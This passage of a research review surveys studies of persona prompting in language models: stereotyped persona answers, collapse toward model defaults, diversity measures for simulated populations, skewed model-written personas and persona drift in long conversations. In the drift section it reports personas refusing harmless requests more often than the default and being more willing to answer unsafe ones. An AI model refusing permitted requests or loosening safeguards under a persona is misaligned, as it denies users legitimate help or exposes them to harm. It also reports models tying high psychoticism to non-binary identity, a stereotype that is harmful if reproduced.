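The compass results all come from forced multiple choice, but Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested free text in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. Each persona combined a group (liberals, conservatives, Black people, white people, men or women) with a view on a related issue, taken from Pew Research Center surveys. Liu and colleagues call a persona *incongruous* if belonging to the group makes the view less likely, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such combinations were common in the Pew data, where 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

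Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, wrote 50 statements for each persona, or 105,000 in all. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned view or its opposite. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the assigned view.

| Issues | No group stated | Group that tends to hold the view | Group that tends to reject it |
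|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The models could usually express the assigned view when no group was mentioned (first column). Adding a group that tends to hold that view made almost no difference, while adding a group that tends to reject it lowered the score, by about 16 points for politics. A pull toward the model's own default can't account for the drop, because it would also have affected the statements with no group. In some of the failures, the models wrote the group's typical view instead of the opposite view the prompt had assigned. The models therefore erred by replacing the assigned view with a group stereotype.

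In a single answer, an error toward the stereotype can look just like a shift toward the default. Suppose a model with no persona supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. If it is told to play a liberal who opposes the policy but supports it anyway, either the stereotype of liberals or the model's default could explain the answer. If it is told to play a conservative who supports the policy but opposes it instead, the answer has moved away from the default, so only the stereotype explains it. Researchers who test only liberal-leaning models with unusual liberal personas could easily mistake one error for the other. The averages in the table combine both directions, so the default may still add to the error in some cases.

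Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models found it easier to express the views they chose by default. They gave the models the original survey questions as multiple choice and compared the answers with the free text. Models were better at expressing the view they had chosen in only 51.5% of cases, barely above chance, and their multiple-choice probabilities explained about 2% of the variation in the free-text scores. The relationship may be weak partly because GPT-3.5 scored close to 100% on most views, which leaves little variation to explain. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a model's questionnaire answers to predict how it will write as a persona.

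Post-training may have given the models a slight default leaning. Among the Llama-based models, those trained only on example replies expressed the assigned view in 81.1% of statements, compared with 90.3% for those also trained on human feedback. The difference was largest for views associated with liberals and with women. But the two groups were trained on different data, so human feedback may not account for the whole difference.

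The gap varied between models. GPT-3.5's score for politics fell from 100% to 83.5% when the view was unusual for the group, but its scores for race and gender hardly changed. Tülu 2 7B, one of the smallest models, fell from 90.0% to 63.8% on politics. All seven models date from 2023, and the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Which groups a demographic profile helps

When people and models judge the same texts, the models' answers can be compared with people's, which the compass tests don't allow. Occhipinti and colleagues used 43,402 ratings from 971 annotators, who judged the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The models used the same scales, so this is also a multiple-choice test. For each group of annotators, the researchers measured whether adding the group's profile to the prompt brought the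 model's ratings closer to the group's.

Adding a profile improved base models' average match with every group shown in the breakdown by gender, race and education. Among post-trained models, it improved the match with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened it for women, Asian and Black annotators, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where the similarity score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. On a five-point scale, a fall of 0.074 equals moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings. Larger models matched people better overall, but a profile helped them no more than it helped small ones.

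Most of the gains and losses did not depend on how well the model represented a particular group. The models initially rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale, while people averaged 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators found the emails slightly less polite than other people did, but an Asian profile raised the post-trained models' politeness ratings.

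This complicates any measure of persona accuracy. A persona answer can be closer to the target than the default is (w below 1) because the prompt has corrected an error the model makes for everyone. A researcher would then mistake this general correction for the persona's perspective. Comparing the answer with those of unrelated personas would reveal the problem.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) found something similar for hate speech. Mistral Medium, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B classified 500 social-media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The models wrote free-text reasoning in character, then chose one of the fixed labels and picked out the words that justified it. Most of the scores concern the label and the selected words rather than the reasoning.

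All three models judged the posts too harshly, with or without a persona. Of 21 single-attribute personas, 11 significantly reduced Mistral Medium's errors, while 16 significantly increased Qwen3's. The personas that helped most with posts about one group often also helped most across all posts. With GPT-OSS, the persona of a Black person was the best overall, reducing the average error from 0.64 to 0.56 of a step on the three-step scale. It was also the best for posts about gender and for posts that targeted nobody. General leniency would explain this better than knowledge of a particular group's experience.

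Different personas often gave the same answers. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When personas differed in only one attribute, such as age, religion or politics, GPT-OSS scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Mistral Medium scored at least 0.83 for every attribute except politics, where it scored 0.57. Qwen3's personas agreed much less, at 0.52 to 0.66.

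GPT-OSS's labels also stayed close to those it gave without a persona, as they would if its default were strong. However, the hate-speech data don't record who the annotators were, so the personas' labels can't be compared with those of the matching groups to confirm a shift toward the default. The data for two easier tasks, answering common-sense questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews, included the annotators' age and ethnicity. On these tasks, the labels from twelve personas agreed with one another at 0.84 or above, and giving a model the matching persona did not significantly improve its results for any group. High agreement is not necessarily an error here, since real people may also agree about whether a film review is positive.

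One post shows how a persona can alter a judgment through stereotypes. The post mocked white South Africans for looking "corporate" in their swimming costumes, and the annotators had labelled it hate speech. GPT-OSS gave it the same label when its persona had a higher education. It chose "offensive" with a left-wing persona and with one that had no formal education, and "normal" with a right-wing persona. When the persona had no formal education, the model's reasoning switched to ungrammatical English and included a comment about its own lack of schooling. The prompt had mentioned only the education level, so the ungrammatical English came from the model.

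### Whether a persona effect carries over

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a persona's effect on one set of questions holds elsewhere. They examined 57 attributes in their seven pairs of base and post-trained models, again measuring how one attribute changed the odds between two answers.

Zhou and colleagues first asked whether persona effects in a base model could predict those in its trained version. One method multiplied every effect by the same number. The other used a separate multiplier for each attribute in each of three tasks (stating opinions, making decisions and judging social situations). They estimated the multipliers from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Separate multipliers gave better predictions in six of the seven model pairs, but the improvements were modest, and only those in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 passed the strictest test. Persona effects therefore follow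 some regular patterns on new questions of the same kind.

Those patterns did not carry over well to other models. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the multipliers from one pair to fit another, the rescaled multipliers predicted worse than a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Allowing a second adjustment removed the losses but brought no significant gain. After the prompt was reworded, new estimates predicted better than rescaled old multipliers in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did less harm.

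An attribute can also lose most of its effect when it appears among other details. In a base model, a trait inserted into a full written profile had only 2–10% of the effect it had alone, though the exact percentages are uncertain because such small effects are sensitive to rounding in the models' calculations. Testing a trait in a one-line persona may therefore be a poor way to predict its effect in a long biography.

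A persona's effect on a model's answers can also be consistent yet differ from the effect found in people. In a separate test using US survey questions, the models matched the direction of the difference between two human groups 57–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time, so survey noise explains little of the models' error.

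## Persona detail and the variety of a simulated population

A simulated population can be too uniform even when each persona's answer looks reasonable. Suppose 1,000 personas rate a proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and they use only one or two of the options where real people would use all five. If the model answers 4 without a persona and nearly every persona also answers 4, the population has collapsed onto the default. If nearly every persona answers 3, it has collapsed onto the neutral point of the scale. If every conservative answers 2 and every liberal answers 5, it has collapsed onto group stereotypes, even though the answers may look varied overall.

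If the model's default answer is 3, the midpoint of the scale, researchers have to change the scale, for example by removing the midpoint, to tell whether answers have collapsed onto the default or the model tends to choose the middle. When a model stereotypes, group labels explain a much larger share of the variation in its answers than they do among people.

Two obvious ways to make a simulated population less uniform are to add more personas and to describe each one in more detail. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested both, with mostly disappointing results.

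### Three measures of variety

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 26 attributes into 2,000 profiles. The attributes ranged from age, country and politics to hobbies, medical history and personality. Removing incomplete or contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, left 1,144 personas. Eight models answered as each persona on the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements rated from 1 to 5. The models also judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. The study compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

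A persona's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare the shapes of the human and simulated clouds.

*Coverage* is the share of people who have at least one persona nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's k-th nearest human neighbor, at distance r_k:

Coverage = (number of people with a persona within r_k) / (number of people)

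Suppose five people answer a question with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and k is 1. Each person's nearest human neighbor is one step away. If 100 personas all answer 3, they are within one step of the people who answered 2, 3 and 4 but not of the people who answered 1 and 5, so Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding another thousand personas who answer 3 would not change the score.

The *Hopkins statistic* (H) measures whether the personas spread out evenly or form clumps. It compares the distances from randomly placed points to the nearest persona (u) with the distances from randomly chosen personas to the nearest other persona (v).

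H = Σu / (Σu + Σv)

H is about 0.5 when personas are scattered at random, near 1 when they are clustered, and near 0 when they are spaced more regularly than chance would produce. For example, suppose the personas form two tight clusters at 1 and 9 on a line, with neighbors 0.1 apart. A random point between the clusters is on average 2 units from the nearest persona, so H = 2/(2 + 0.1) = 0.95. If the personas were instead at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, a random point would be 0.25 from the nearest one on average, and H would be 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

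*Local intrinsic dimension* (LID) estimates in how many independent ways the personas differ. Imagine a model that gives each persona a single level of overall cheerfulness and derives all 44 answers from it. The personas would lie along a line, and a line that winds through the human cloud can pass close to most people. Xiao and colleagues' illustration of such a line has a Coverage of 0.89. LID detects the problem by using the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k from one persona to its k nearest neighbors:

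LID = −1 / [average of log(r_ℓ / r_k) for ℓ = 1 to k − 1]

Neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1, as expected on a line. Distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7, because most neighbors in a space with many dimensions are almost equally far away.

### Simulated populations compared with people

The table gives the results for personality. "Options used" is the effective number of answers per statement, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all five are equally common. The last two columns measure how well the personas expressed their assigned traits.

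| Population | Options used | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Trait fidelity (ρ) | Gap between high and low (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
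| CoSER-Llama 8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B | 3.58 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matched people on all three measures. Seven of the eight produced clumpier populations than the human one, with about half its dimension or less. Qwen3 4B came near four-fifths of the people, but its personas still differed in far fewer independent ways. (A perfect score on Coverage is not quite the right benchmark. If k were 5, a fresh sample of 1,144 people would miss about one person in ten by chance.)

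MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had the most varied answers but the worst Coverage. Its personas differed in many ways but rarely resembled real people, and they followed their assigned traits poorly. Their self-introductions suggest that much of this variety was noise. Each persona wrote three, and differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in writing style, so two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as two by different personas.

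CoSER-Llama 8B, which another team had trained to play literary characters, showed the clearest collapse onto a neutral answer. It answered only 1, 3 or 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3. Some of those were appropriate, because each persona's profile assigned it a low, neutral or high level of each trait. But if the three levels were equally common, a model that followed the profiles literally would choose 3 only about a third of the time. The study compares personas with people and not with the same model without a persona, so the preference for 3 could also be the model's default.

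Adding more personas did not make the simulated populations as varied as human ones. Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of between 50 and 1,100 personas, five times at each size. Human samples soon approached their full Coverage and dimension, while the simulated samples improved slowly and stayed far below the human levels. The simulated populations also became clumpier as they grew. Personas that run on one model share its errors, so adding more doesn't average those errors away.

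Part of the difference may come from the profiles. The personas' attributes were assigned independently, unlike those of real people, and the personas came from several countries while the human sample was American. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide human sample would be even harder to cover. This is plausible, but Nigerian or Indian personas could also fall outside the range of American answers because they were portrayed accurately. In a check that partly addresses this concern, Qwen3 32B answered using the profiles of the 2,058 human participants. Its answers still split into separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, whereas the people's answers were spread evenly. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, so the check supports the main result but doesn't establish the size of the gap.

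The models also don't include the leading general-purpose systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Larger models didn't do consistently better within the Qwen3 family, but the range from 4 to 32 billion parameters is too narrow to predict the behavior of much larger systems.

### Following a persona and exaggerating it

A model that follows its instructions more closely can produce a less realistic population. Xiao and colleagues measured *fidelity* as the rank correlation between personas' assigned levels of a trait and their questionnaire scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores follow the assigned order exactly. They also measured the gap between personas with high and low levels using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

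Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6, and Qwen3 32B's gap was 13.7. Extraverted personas gave the most extraverted answers available and introverted personas gave the most introverted, with little variation within either group. This resembles demographic stereotyping, but is based on a personality trait.

Xiao and colleagues point out that ordinary group differences in personality have a d of about 0.1 to 0.5 and that researchers consider 2 "huge". But those figures describe groups such as men and women, whereas the personas were assigned to opposite ends of the trait being measured. If people's scores on a trait followed a normal curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4.1. Gaps of 7 to 14 still exceed that, but the values near 4 for Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama 8B do not look extreme.

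The three-level profiles also make personas more likely to cluster. Taken literally, "high extraversion" gives no basis for making one such persona slightly more outgoing than another, while real extraverts vary. Finer trait descriptions might therefore reduce the exaggeration, although the study didn't test them. Ignoring the instructions doesn't help either, since MiniMax had both the lowest fidelity and the lowest Coverage.

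Further training on role-play narrowed the populations in the two cases where Xiao and colleagues could compare models before and after it. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when Llama 3.1 8B was trained into CoSER-Llama. Qwen3 32B's Coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after training on example role-plays, and a related model that also had reinforcement learning (training by rewarding preferred outputs) scored 0.38. Turning off Qwen3 32B's step-by-step reasoning left its Coverage at 0.64. All of the starting models had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from the study how much of the collapse ordinary assistant training causes.

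### Moral judgments without political camps

On the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, so the personas did not collapse into political stereotypes in this task. The political label may have had no effect in most models. Across 1,144 personas, even a meaningless label with four possible values would appear to explain about 0.26% of the variation by chance (3/1,143), and most of the models' figures were 0.2% or 0.3%.

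This is only limited evidence that models ignore politics. The dilemmas described disputes between the narrator and other people, with answers ranging from "the author is wrong" to "others are wrong", and many had no obvious political side. The prompt also told the model to judge as an impartial outsider, which could have encouraged it to set the persona aside. There were no human answers to these dilemmas, so we don't know how much ideology influences people's judgments of them.

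Some models gave almost every persona the same judgment. Qwen3 4B used an average of 1.2 effective options per dilemma, and on 17 of the 131 dilemmas it gave all 1,144 personas the same answer. A strong default would produce this much agreement, but the study didn't measure one. Qwen3 32B gave two very different personas the same neutral rating on a sensitive question, which fits either a neutral default or a habit of choosing the midpoint.

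CoSER-Llama 8B chose 3, the neutral answer, for most of the personality statements, but it used 4.27 effective options on the moral dilemmas, the most of any model. Its neutral answers were therefore specific to the task, and testing variety on one questionnaire can't establish how varied the same personas will be on another.

In free text, the models tended to keep the most visible parts of a profile. On average, 89% of self-introductions stated the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class. Xiao and colleagues counted keywords, so they could have missed indirect signs of class, such as a neighborhood or a job. Even so, readers would notice differences in country more easily than differences in class.

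### Adding attributes to a persona

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding detail to personas made them more alike inside the models it tested. Detail ought to have the opposite effect. Two retired men from the same region, for example, may hold similar views in a simulation until the prompt mentions that one is a union organizer and the other owned a factory.

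The researchers started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and personal background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising, website design and lifestyle. For each answer, they recorded the activity in the model's final layer, a long list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. They averaged these lists to get one point per persona and measured the average distance between the points.

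| Model | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 |

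Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this contraction *persona manifold collapse*, where the manifold is the region the personas' internal representations occupy. For the post-trained Qwen 72B, the average distance fell by 59%, and almost half of the original distance disappeared when the prompt mentioned education. These figures come from the paper's main results table. One of the paper's captions gives different values for the richer personas, but those values also fall.

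The percentage drops in distance are larger for post-trained models, which the study takes as evidence that post-training amplifies the collapse. The distances suggest a different reading. With only age and gender, post-training made the personas much more distinct (14.38 against 9.13 in the base model for Qwen 72B). With all five attributes, the base and post-trained versions were about equally spread out (5.97 and 5.90). Post-training increased the separation between simple personas, and adding attributes removed that increase.

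The contraction seems to depend on how many different attributes the model has to combine, and on which ones. Prompt length doesn't explain it. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and expanded the description from 15 tokens to 2,050, the average distance between personas in Qwen 72B went from 14.57 to 15.39. Rewording the personas also changed the distance very little. In the same model, personas built from attributes that had worked well in earlier tests were 15.78 apart, compared with 5.88 for attributes that had worked badly. However, the researchers found these combinations by searching, and the results varied. Politics often appeared in the bad combinations, but politics with gender was one of the good ones for Qwen 72B.

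The distance between personas' internal representations is only indirect evidence of how much their answers differ. Two personas with similar representations can still choose opposite options, and two with distant representations can choose the same one. The contraction also doesn't show whether the personas move toward the assistant's default. Showing that would require measuring their distance from a model without a persona, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report.

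A second experiment compared answers, using human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. It selected pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly and tested whether the matching personas disagreed to a similar degree. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, so the groups furthest apart among people were usually not the furthest apart in the simulation. Selecting only pairs with strong disagreement makes a high correlation harder to obtain, because the human differences vary less. A low correlation means the model ranked the differences wrongly, which can happen whether the personas are too similar or too different.

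Simple personas also did better in the practical tests. When models predicted whether brands' social-media posts would attract high or low engagement, averaging the predictions of age-and-gender personas gave 61.8% accuracy. Detailed customer profiles written by a model scored 52.7%, and expert-defined ones scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing. But the detailed profiles described each brand's ideal customers, while a broader public may have seen the posts. The personas therefore differed in whom they represented as well as in how detailed they were.

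### Separating persona detail from interaction

Developers of simulations often add persona detail and interaction at the same time. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) varied them separately, using seven models from different companies and 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, on subjects such as capitalism, religion and AI art. The study used the same 20 fictional Americans at four levels of detail, plus a fifth condition with no persona.

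At the first level, the prompt gave only an occupation, such as elementary school teacher. The second level added a name, age, race, gender and place, so the teacher became Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The third added education, income, family, religion and politics, and the last added a life story of about 150 words. A separate model extracted individual opinions from each answer, and Yao converted the opinions into vectors and measured the average distance between them. The distance between two opinions is 0 when their vectors point in the same direction and rises as their meanings diverge.

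When each persona answered alone, the average distance across the seven models rose from 0.599 without a persona to 0.659 with an occupation. Adding basic demographics brought it to 0.652, further attributes to 0.655 and a life story to 0.672. The occupation alone thus produced about four-fifths of the total gain. On Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, opinions were more varied with the occupation alone than with the demographics added. People comparing 42 matched pairs of responses also judged the occupation-only response broader somewhat more often (38% against 29% of judgments), but this difference could be due to chance.

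Personas moved each model's answers away from those it gave without one, so Yao's results don't show a complete collapse onto the default. Yao suggests that stereotyping might explain why extra demographic details sometimes narrowed the range of opinions. For example, a model may associate fewer views on capitalism with a Black teacher in Atlanta than with a teacher whose race and city aren't specified. But the experiment adds several attributes at once, so it can't identify which of them, if any, triggers a stereotype.

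Using more personas added new types of opinion. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five, 59–82% of the types of opinion in each group had no close match in the other groups. Some of that difference is sampling noise, since about 29% were unmatched even between two random halves of the answers generated without a persona. But going from 5 to 20 personas barely increased the average distance between opinions. This fits with Xiao and colleagues' result, because a larger population can add new remarks and still miss the parts of the human range that the model never produces. Yao has no human answers to the same questions for comparison, and measures only how many viewpoints appear, not whether their frequencies are realistic.

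Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or asking the model to consider diverse perspectives had negligible effects on variety. The occupation sentence increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simple methods like these.

Detailed personas added less variety when agents talked to each other than when they answered alone. For answers given alone, moving from no persona to the full life story increased the number of distinct types of opinion by 46%, after adjusting for the number of opinions. In three-round discussions among five agents, the increase was 15%. Yao attributes the smaller gain to agents converging once they can read one another's answers. However, the solitary condition used 20 personas and the discussions used five. Fewer personas would probably bring fewer new viewpoints, so part of the difference may not be due to discussion.

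### When a model writes the personas

Researchers often ask a model to write detailed personas. A census may give the number of women in Ohio aged 30 to 39, but it doesn't record what they value or do at weekends. If the model fills these gaps with its own assumptions, its defaults enter the population before researchers ask the personas any questions.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to match each one. The prompt contained only the answers to 24 yes/no questions, so the models had to choose the person's gender, race, religion, politics and other characteristics themselves. GPT-4o had produced the answers in earlier work while simulating a group of students, so they were not direct human data. All five models received the same input, so their populations can still be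 usefully compared. The table gives the percentage of invented people with each characteristic, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Centrist | Progressive | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 1 | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 33 | 2 | 65 | 23 |
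| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 43 | 10 | 37 | 37 |

One model invented a population that was 91% women, while another invented no women. The questionnaires can't explain these results, which reflect each model's own default and barely changed from run to run. In all five populations, the average age was between 28 and 32, nobody was Muslim or Jewish, and most people lived in large American cities or London and worked in fields that require a high level of education.

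In the political columns, GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly invented centrists, which is like choosing the middle of a scale, while the smaller Llama model mostly invented progressives. A researcher who later surveyed Claude's personas and found moderate opinions might attribute them to the way the personas answered, even though Claude had written nine in ten of them as centrists.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory of personality that covers aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's population and from 3% to 97% in Claude's. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, so the most likely explanation is a harmful stereotype. The larger Llama model showed a different stereotype, making 94% of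 its high-psychoticism people men, up from 78%. Every model also made these people more progressive, and none produced any conservatives.

None of this appeared in the personality scores. When the models answered the original questionnaire as their invented people, the average scores stayed fairly close to the starting scores. The test was easy because the descriptions often paraphrased the questionnaire items, but it shows that a population can pass a check on the attributes a researcher specified and still be badly skewed on those the model added.

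Skewed personas can change the result of a simulation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate US presidential elections. They first drew 1,000 profiles per state from census data on age, sex, race and similar facts, without using a model. They then made three more versions of the population. In the first, a model filled in measurable attributes such as income and occupation from fixed categories. In the second, it also added subjective details, including political affiliation. In the third, it wrote a free description from the census facts.

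When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes, the plain census profiles came closest to the actual 2024 result, a Republican win. As the model supplied more of the persona content, the simulated vote moved further toward the Democrats, and with the free descriptions the Democratic candidate won every state. State winners are a coarse measure because a small change in votes can flip a closely divided state, but winning every state also requires majorities in the most Republican ones. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

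The same model cast the votes in every version of this comparison, so its default voting preferences alone can't explain why the result changed with the persona text. Li and colleagues also had every model vote using personas that the other models had written, and the bias persisted. The drift could still involve both stages, writing the personas and voting. The persona writer might make too many people Democrats, or it might describe a Republican voter as a warm person who loves hiking and community events, which the voting model then associates with Democrats. Li and colleagues found that descriptions became more positive in tone as models wrote more of the text, which would fit the second possibility but doesn't prove it.

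The drift also appeared on questions unrelated to elections. As models supplied more of the description, personas more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering as the more valuable college major, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare these with, so the census profiles may have been wrong as well. Still, a car company that relied on the richer personas would get different advice from one that used the census profiles.

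The index w can miss an error of this kind. If a model writes a rural Texan as a progressive and the persona then gives progressive answers, w is 0 because the answers match the view in the prompt. Researchers can find the error only by comparing the written population with real Texans before the survey begins.

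## Long conversations and the internal representation of the default

In most of the tests described so far, a persona answered only one question. A simulated deliberator has to answer as the same person for many turns, while its persona prompt gets further back in the text. Two studies followed models through long conversations, one by scoring their replies for personality and the other by measuring activity inside the network. Their results seem to conflict, because fictional characters drifted toward the default assistant, but the default assistant drifted away from its usual character in some conversations.

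### Eight characters over 102 rounds

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and one small and one large model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron families. Each model received a persona prompt with a paragraph describing the character, along with instructions not to reveal that it was an AI.

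Each model had two kinds of conversation as each character. In an interview, it answered 102 messages about the character's life, such as where the character grew up and which fear they had overcome. In a task conversation, it answered 102 messages that real users had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model also had both conversations without a persona, so that the default had long conversations too. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the messages in different orders, which gave 36 conversations per model.

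They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, with 11 or 12 rounds between cuts. At each cut, they added a test question as the user's next message and recorded the reply. They asked the same questions at every cut, restarting from the cut each time so that no question could influence a later one.

The personality test had 44 open-ended questions about the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how far each persona's scores were from the character's reference scores (the target) and from the model's scores without a persona (the default).

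As the conversations went on, the personas' scores moved away from the characters' scores and toward the default. They came closer to the default in task conversations than in interviews, but at most cuts their distance from the character was about the same in both. This is possible because the distances are averages over several traits. Suppose a character scores 5 for extraversion and 3 for openness, and the default is 3 for both. A persona that scores 4 and 4 is on average one point from the character and one point from the default. A persona that scores 3 and 3 is also one point from the character on average, but matches the default.

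The same judge model also rated the replies within the conversations for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. In task conversations these ratings were significantly lower by about round 7 and did not recover. In interviews they were significantly lower only in the last rounds.

A persona could lose its character without returning to the default, for example if its replies became confused or generic. To check for this, the researchers used software to find sets of words that distinguished persona replies from default replies before any conversation. Gemini's Gaston persona tended to use "Magnificent", while the default replies contained phrases like "As an AI". Over the conversations, the personas' typical words became rarer and the default's became more common. After the full conversations, the software found 41% fewer sets of words that distinguished the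 two. This is good evidence that the models were returning to their default manner of writing.

The evidence from refusals is more mixed. The personas were at first more willing than the default to answer unsafe requests, and this difference shrank over time, as it would in a return to the default. But they also refused harmless requests more often than the default did, and in interviews these refusals became more frequent, when a return to the default would have made them rarer. One persona, the teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, which the model without a persona gave.

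Larger models drifted less, though the drift was still significant in the largest ones. The longest conversations had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fit within every model's context window of at least 131,000.

These results apply only indirectly to simulated deliberators. The characters are famous and exaggerated, so they have more distinctive traits to lose than a persona built from census data. The test measured personality traits, not policy opinions, and a persona could lose its theatrical manner but still oppose a carbon tax. The personality ratings came from a model, which matched one researcher's ratings exactly in 62% of a sample of 50 and to within one point in 88%. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot use. Simulated deliberators usually talk for far fewer rounds, so the early decline in task conversations may be the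 most relevant result.

The two kinds of conversation differed in other ways besides whether they contained tasks. The interviewer greeted the character by name and asked only about its life and opinions, while several of the users' messages, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", plainly address an AI system. A policy discussion falls between the two, because it sets a task but asks for the persona's own views.

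### Locating the assistant inside the network

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model is to its default assistant persona at any moment. They used the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute at each token. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from lawyer and gamer to oracle and ghost. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model had adopted the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the last group. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of a role's remaining replies to get its *role vector*.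 Because every role answered the same questions, the differences between vectors mostly reflect the speaker rather than the topic.

For the default, the models answered the same questions with no prompt or with a neutral one, such as an instruction to respond as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = (average default activation) − (average of the role vectors)

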